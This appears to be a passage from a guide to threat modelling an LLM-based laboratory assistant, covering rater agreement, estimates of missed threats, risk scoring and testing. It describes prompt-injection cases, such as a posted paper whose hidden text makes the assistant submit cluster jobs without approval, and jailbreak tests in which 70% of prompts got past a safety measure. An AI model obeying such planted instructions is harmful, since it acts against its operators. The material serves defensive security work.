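| **Total** | 22 | 18 | 40 |

The analysts agree on 18 + 12 = 30 of the 40 candidates, so the observed agreement is 0.75. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The engineer accepts 60% of the candidates and the biologist 55%. If they had judged at random at those rates, both would accept 0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33 of the candidates and both would reject 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18, so chance agreement is 0.51. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the analysts achieved:

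κ = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance) = (0.75 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.49

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A kappa of 0.49 is "moderate" on one widely used scale and "discrete" on the scale used in *Beyond Words* (2024), a study of language models in risk analysis. The number is more informative than either label if it is reported with its uncertainty. With forty candidates, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.76.

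Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is less reliable in smaller samples. In *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on AI governance, two raters scored seven mechanisms on a four-point scale. They agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. Kappa was 0.74 when small differences counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all differences counted equally. Changing a single rating would have raised the weighted figure to 0.87. The paper therefore also reports the raw agreement, and the laboratory should publish its whole table for the same reason.

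Kappa can also mislead when nearly all the judgements are the same. Suppose both analysts had accepted the same 36 of the 40 candidates, and each had also accepted two that the other rejected. They would agree on 90% of the candidates, yet kappa would be slightly below zero, because two people who accept almost everything would agree about that often by chance.

The analysts have to calculate agreement before they discuss the ten disputed candidates, because they will agree afterwards. In larger groups, a senior person may decide the outcome by speaking first. As a remedy, Le describes the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously in several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers each time. Two colleagues can't be anonymous to each other, but writing down their reasons gives them some of the same protection.

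After the discussion, the laboratory accepts 25 threats and rejects 15. This consensus can still be wrong. If both analysts wrongly think that a certain file format cannot contain code, they will both reject a real threat, and their agreement will raise kappa.

### How many threats did both analysts miss?

The two free lists give a rough estimate. Sixteen of the biologist's 24 threats were also on the engineer's list, so the engineer found two thirds of them. If the engineer found two thirds of all threats, then the engineer's 20 threats are two thirds of 30:

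estimated total = 24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30

The analysts found 28 between them, which suggests they missed only two. This estimate uses capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. Software engineers use it to estimate how many defects their inspectors have missed.

The estimate is almost certainly too low. It assumes that the two analysts search independently and that every threat is about equally easy to find, but some threats are famous and others are obscure. Suppose the 16 threats that both analysts found are the famous ones, which anybody in the field would list. Of the rest, the biologist found eight and the engineer found four, with no overlap. The calculation for these threats is 8 × 4 ÷ 0, which is undefined, so there could be a dozen obscure threats or several hundred.

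The catalogues confirm this in the example. After discussion, the analysts kept six of the twelve candidates that the catalogues added, so the free lists had missed at least six real threats, not two. The true total could be higher, because the catalogues would also omit any attack that nobody in the field has thought of.

The estimate also depends on what counts as the same threat. "A paper takes over the assistant" and "hidden text starts a job" might be one threat or two. If the analysts had matched 12 pairs instead of 16, the estimate would be 40 instead of 30. Someone who wrote neither list should therefore do the matching.

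More analysts would improve the estimate. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014), a case study of software inspection, gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable estimates. Other versions of the method allow for defects that are harder to find and for inspectors of unequal skill, as *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) explains. The laboratory has only two analysts, so it should report 30 as a probable underestimate of the true total.

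Another check is to repeat the search with a different method. Aviv and colleagues found 48 threats to AP2 with MAESTRO, a method for multi-agent systems. They then ran STRIDE-GPT, which uses a language model to apply STRIDE to a description of a system. It produced 124 threat scenarios, which covered 32 of the 48 threats at least partly. Two outside specialists confirmed that the other 16 were genuine and distinct, so a team that used only STRIDE-GPT would have missed them.

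None of the 124 scenarios was new. Capture-recapture would then give an estimate of 48 × 32 ÷ 32 = 48, which would mean the list was complete. That is hard to believe of any list. Aviv and colleagues admit that they gave the tool the same account of the protocol's stages and security properties that they had used, so anything missing from that account could be missing from both results.

A "completeness score" may not estimate how many threats are missing from a threat model. *Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, reports a score of 0.93 out of 1 for a threat model of LLM systems. The score reflects how many of the model's seven kinds of system asset exist in a real system, Mistral Small 3.1.

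### Ranking the threats

The laboratory cannot deal with 25 threats at once, so it has to rank them. Many teams do this by multiplying likelihood by harm, but the likelihoods are often invented. Suppose the analysts put the chance of an injected job (record 1) at 5% a year and the damage at €60,000, which gives an expected loss of €3,000. They put the chance of runaway jobs (record 22) at 40% and the damage at €5,000, which gives €2,000. If the chance of an injected job is actually 3%, its expected loss falls to €1,800 and the order reverses. Nobody has the data to distinguish 3% from 5%, so the calculation can't establish which threat ranks higher.

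Invented likelihoods are easy to recognise because they have no source and often look too precise. Le recommends changing the least certain inputs and checking whether the conclusion still holds. Le also warns against taking a model's numbers from a group of experts and then asking the same experts whether the results look right.

Expert opinion has limits even in large groups. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of LLM risks with a ranking based on recorded incidents. The weighted kappa was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement may be no better than chance. Incident records also have gaps, so this doesn't prove the experts wrong, but it is a reason not to treat an expert vote as a measurement of risk.

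**FRAME** tries to replace guesses with published results. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, developed it for attacks on machine-learning models, so it suits the laboratory's classifier better than its agent. The owner of a system answers a questionnaire about one type of attacker. FRAME then calculates three numbers for each attack:

- **Feasibility** is the product of the conditions that the attack needs, each scored from 0 to 1. The method then converts the products to a logarithmic scale and rescales them to run from 0 to 1.
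- **Success rate** is an average from published experiments, with more weight on experiments that resemble the system.
- **Impact** combines the owner's scores for the kinds of harm that the attack causes.

The risk score is the product of feasibility, success rate and impact, multiplied by ten. If evasion of the cell classifier has a feasibility of 0.6, a published success rate of 0.5 and an impact of 0.8, its score is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4. FRAME calculates scores for digital and physical attacks separately and then combines them.

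Two inconsistencies in the paper make this hard to repeat. Shapira and colleagues write that impact rises with the severity of the harms, but their printed formula multiplies (1 − severity) for each harm, so impact falls as severity rises. For a single harm of severity 0.8, the formula gives an impact of 0.2 instead of 0.8, which lowers the score from 2.4 to 0.6. They probably left out a "1 −" at the start. In their main example, a system that ranks product reviews, a figure gives the top score of 5.984 to an attack that slows the system down, while the text gives it to evasion. A later figure matches the text, so an owner who read only the first figure would defend against the wrong attack.

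The rescaling also appears to give the most feasible attack on any system a feasibility of 1, however well protected the system is, so a score of 6 may not mean the same thing in two different laboratories.

Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, and three experts rated its accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. The experts judged as a group after seeing FRAME's output, so the output and each other's opinions may have influenced them. A better test would have them rank the attacks before seeing that output. A language model extracted the success rates from papers, and it scored 0.8 for accuracy in a manual check of 50 records. Using published evidence is still better than guessing, and the laboratory could look up a few success rates by hand.

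**AIVSS** is designed for agents. Aviv and colleagues use version 0.5 of this scoring system, which averages two scores from 0 to 10. One is the base score from CVSS, the usual measure of how severe a software flaw is. The other is the sum of ten factors that make an agent more dangerous, such as memory and the use of tools, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. They multiply the average by 0.97, because their attacks are demonstrations and not crimes that someone has observed. Poisoned context before a payment, for example, has a CVSS score of 8.3 and an agent score of 6.5:

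(8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2

This score falls in the High band, which starts at 7.0. Eight of the 48 threats reach that band in at least one type of deployment. A threat's score can vary by deployment. For example, reuse of a payment authorisation scores 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 when several agents can use it at once.

AIVSS averages the CVSS score with the agent score, so it can underrate attacks that don't involve the LLM. If a thief steals the password to the laboratory's job account without involving the LLM, the agent score is zero. Even with the maximum CVSS score of 10, the result is 10 ÷ 2 × 0.97, or about 4.9, which is only Medium. The laboratory therefore shouldn't use AIVSS to rank an ordinary break-in against a prompt injection.

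Aviv and colleagues tested whether other people would reproduce the scores that one person had assigned. Eight outside raters scored a selection of 25 threats, and 111 of their 120 ratings fell in the original severity band. This is good evidence that the scoring rules are clear, but weaker evidence that the scores are right, since the bands are wide (Medium runs from 4.0 to 6.9) and the raters were given a ready-made list of threats. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.80, but its interval extended down to 0.52.

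Three levels of priority, with a written reason for each rating, probably suit a small laboratory best. Record 1 is rated high because anyone can post a paper and the LLM can submit jobs without approval. A reviewer can check both of those facts, but not an estimate such as "5%".

### Testing a sample

Because the judgements so far rest on reasoning, the analysts test every high-priority threat, plus a few drawn at random from the low-priority and rejected ones. The random sample can reveal threats that were ranked too low, which a team would miss if it tested only its top threats. Aviv and colleagues, for instance, built a test system and demonstrated attacks for all eight of their High threats. This shows that those attacks can work, but not that the other 40 threats deserve their lower scores.

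For record 1, the engineer writes a fake paper with a hidden instruction to submit a harmless job called "test". The assistant reads it 50 times on a copy of the system disconnected from the real cluster. If no job appears, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the rule of thumb that zero successes in *n* attempts are compatible with a rate of up to about 3 ÷ *n*. If the assistant reads a thousand papers a year and an attacker can post as many as they like, 6% is far too high to dismiss the threat. A real attacker would also change the wording after each failure.

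The record should state the model's version, its settings and the number of attempts, as Le recommends for any test of a language model. Such a test can show whether a control is adequate. For his thesis, Karagjaur sent Mistral Small 100 prompts from a public collection of jailbreaks. Of the prompts that applied, 78% produced harmful output without the official safety measure and 70% with it. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few prompts, but a measure that still lets 70% through is clearly not enough.

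### Publishing the record

The laboratory publishes the question, the assumptions, the diagram, the saved catalogue files, both free lists as the analysts first wrote them, all forty records and the test results. It withholds the details of any weakness it hasn't yet fixed, and says that it has withheld them.

Recording rejected threats lets a reviewer tell whether the analysts considered a threat and dismissed it or never thought of it. It also saves work later. If the laboratory starts to study patients' cells, record 36 already contains the condition for reopening that threat.

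Some published exercises do part of this. Aviv and colleagues provide their full table of scores in an online repository, and Karagjaur released his code and data. Sharif's thesis (2023), *Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems*, which presents an early version of ThreatFinderAI, includes the experts' threat lists in an appendix. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* goes further because it is a registered report: the researchers submitted their plan for review before they collected the data. A laboratory could likewise publish its rules for accepting and ranking threats before it starts, so that others can check that it did not adjust them to get a convenient result.

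Readers can catch some errors in a published record with simple arithmetic. Le checked an earlier literature summary and found that all 49 of its references were genuine. But its selection figures (400 works found, 200 screened, 150 excluded and 50 included) implied that nobody had rejected any work after reading it in full. Le considered this so unlikely that he discarded the figures. He also admits that his own review does not yet include the full record of searches that he asks of others. The laboratory's totals are easy to check, since 28 threats from the free lists and 12 from the catalogues make 40, as do the 25 accepted and 15 rejected.

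The best check is for a second team to repeat the exercise with the same question, diagram and catalogue versions, but without seeing the laboratory's list of threats. If the second team accepts a threat that the laboratory rejected, comparing their written reasons will show whether they disagree about the attack or about the system. The second team may also find threats that the laboratory's two analysts missed and that appear nowhere in the forty records.
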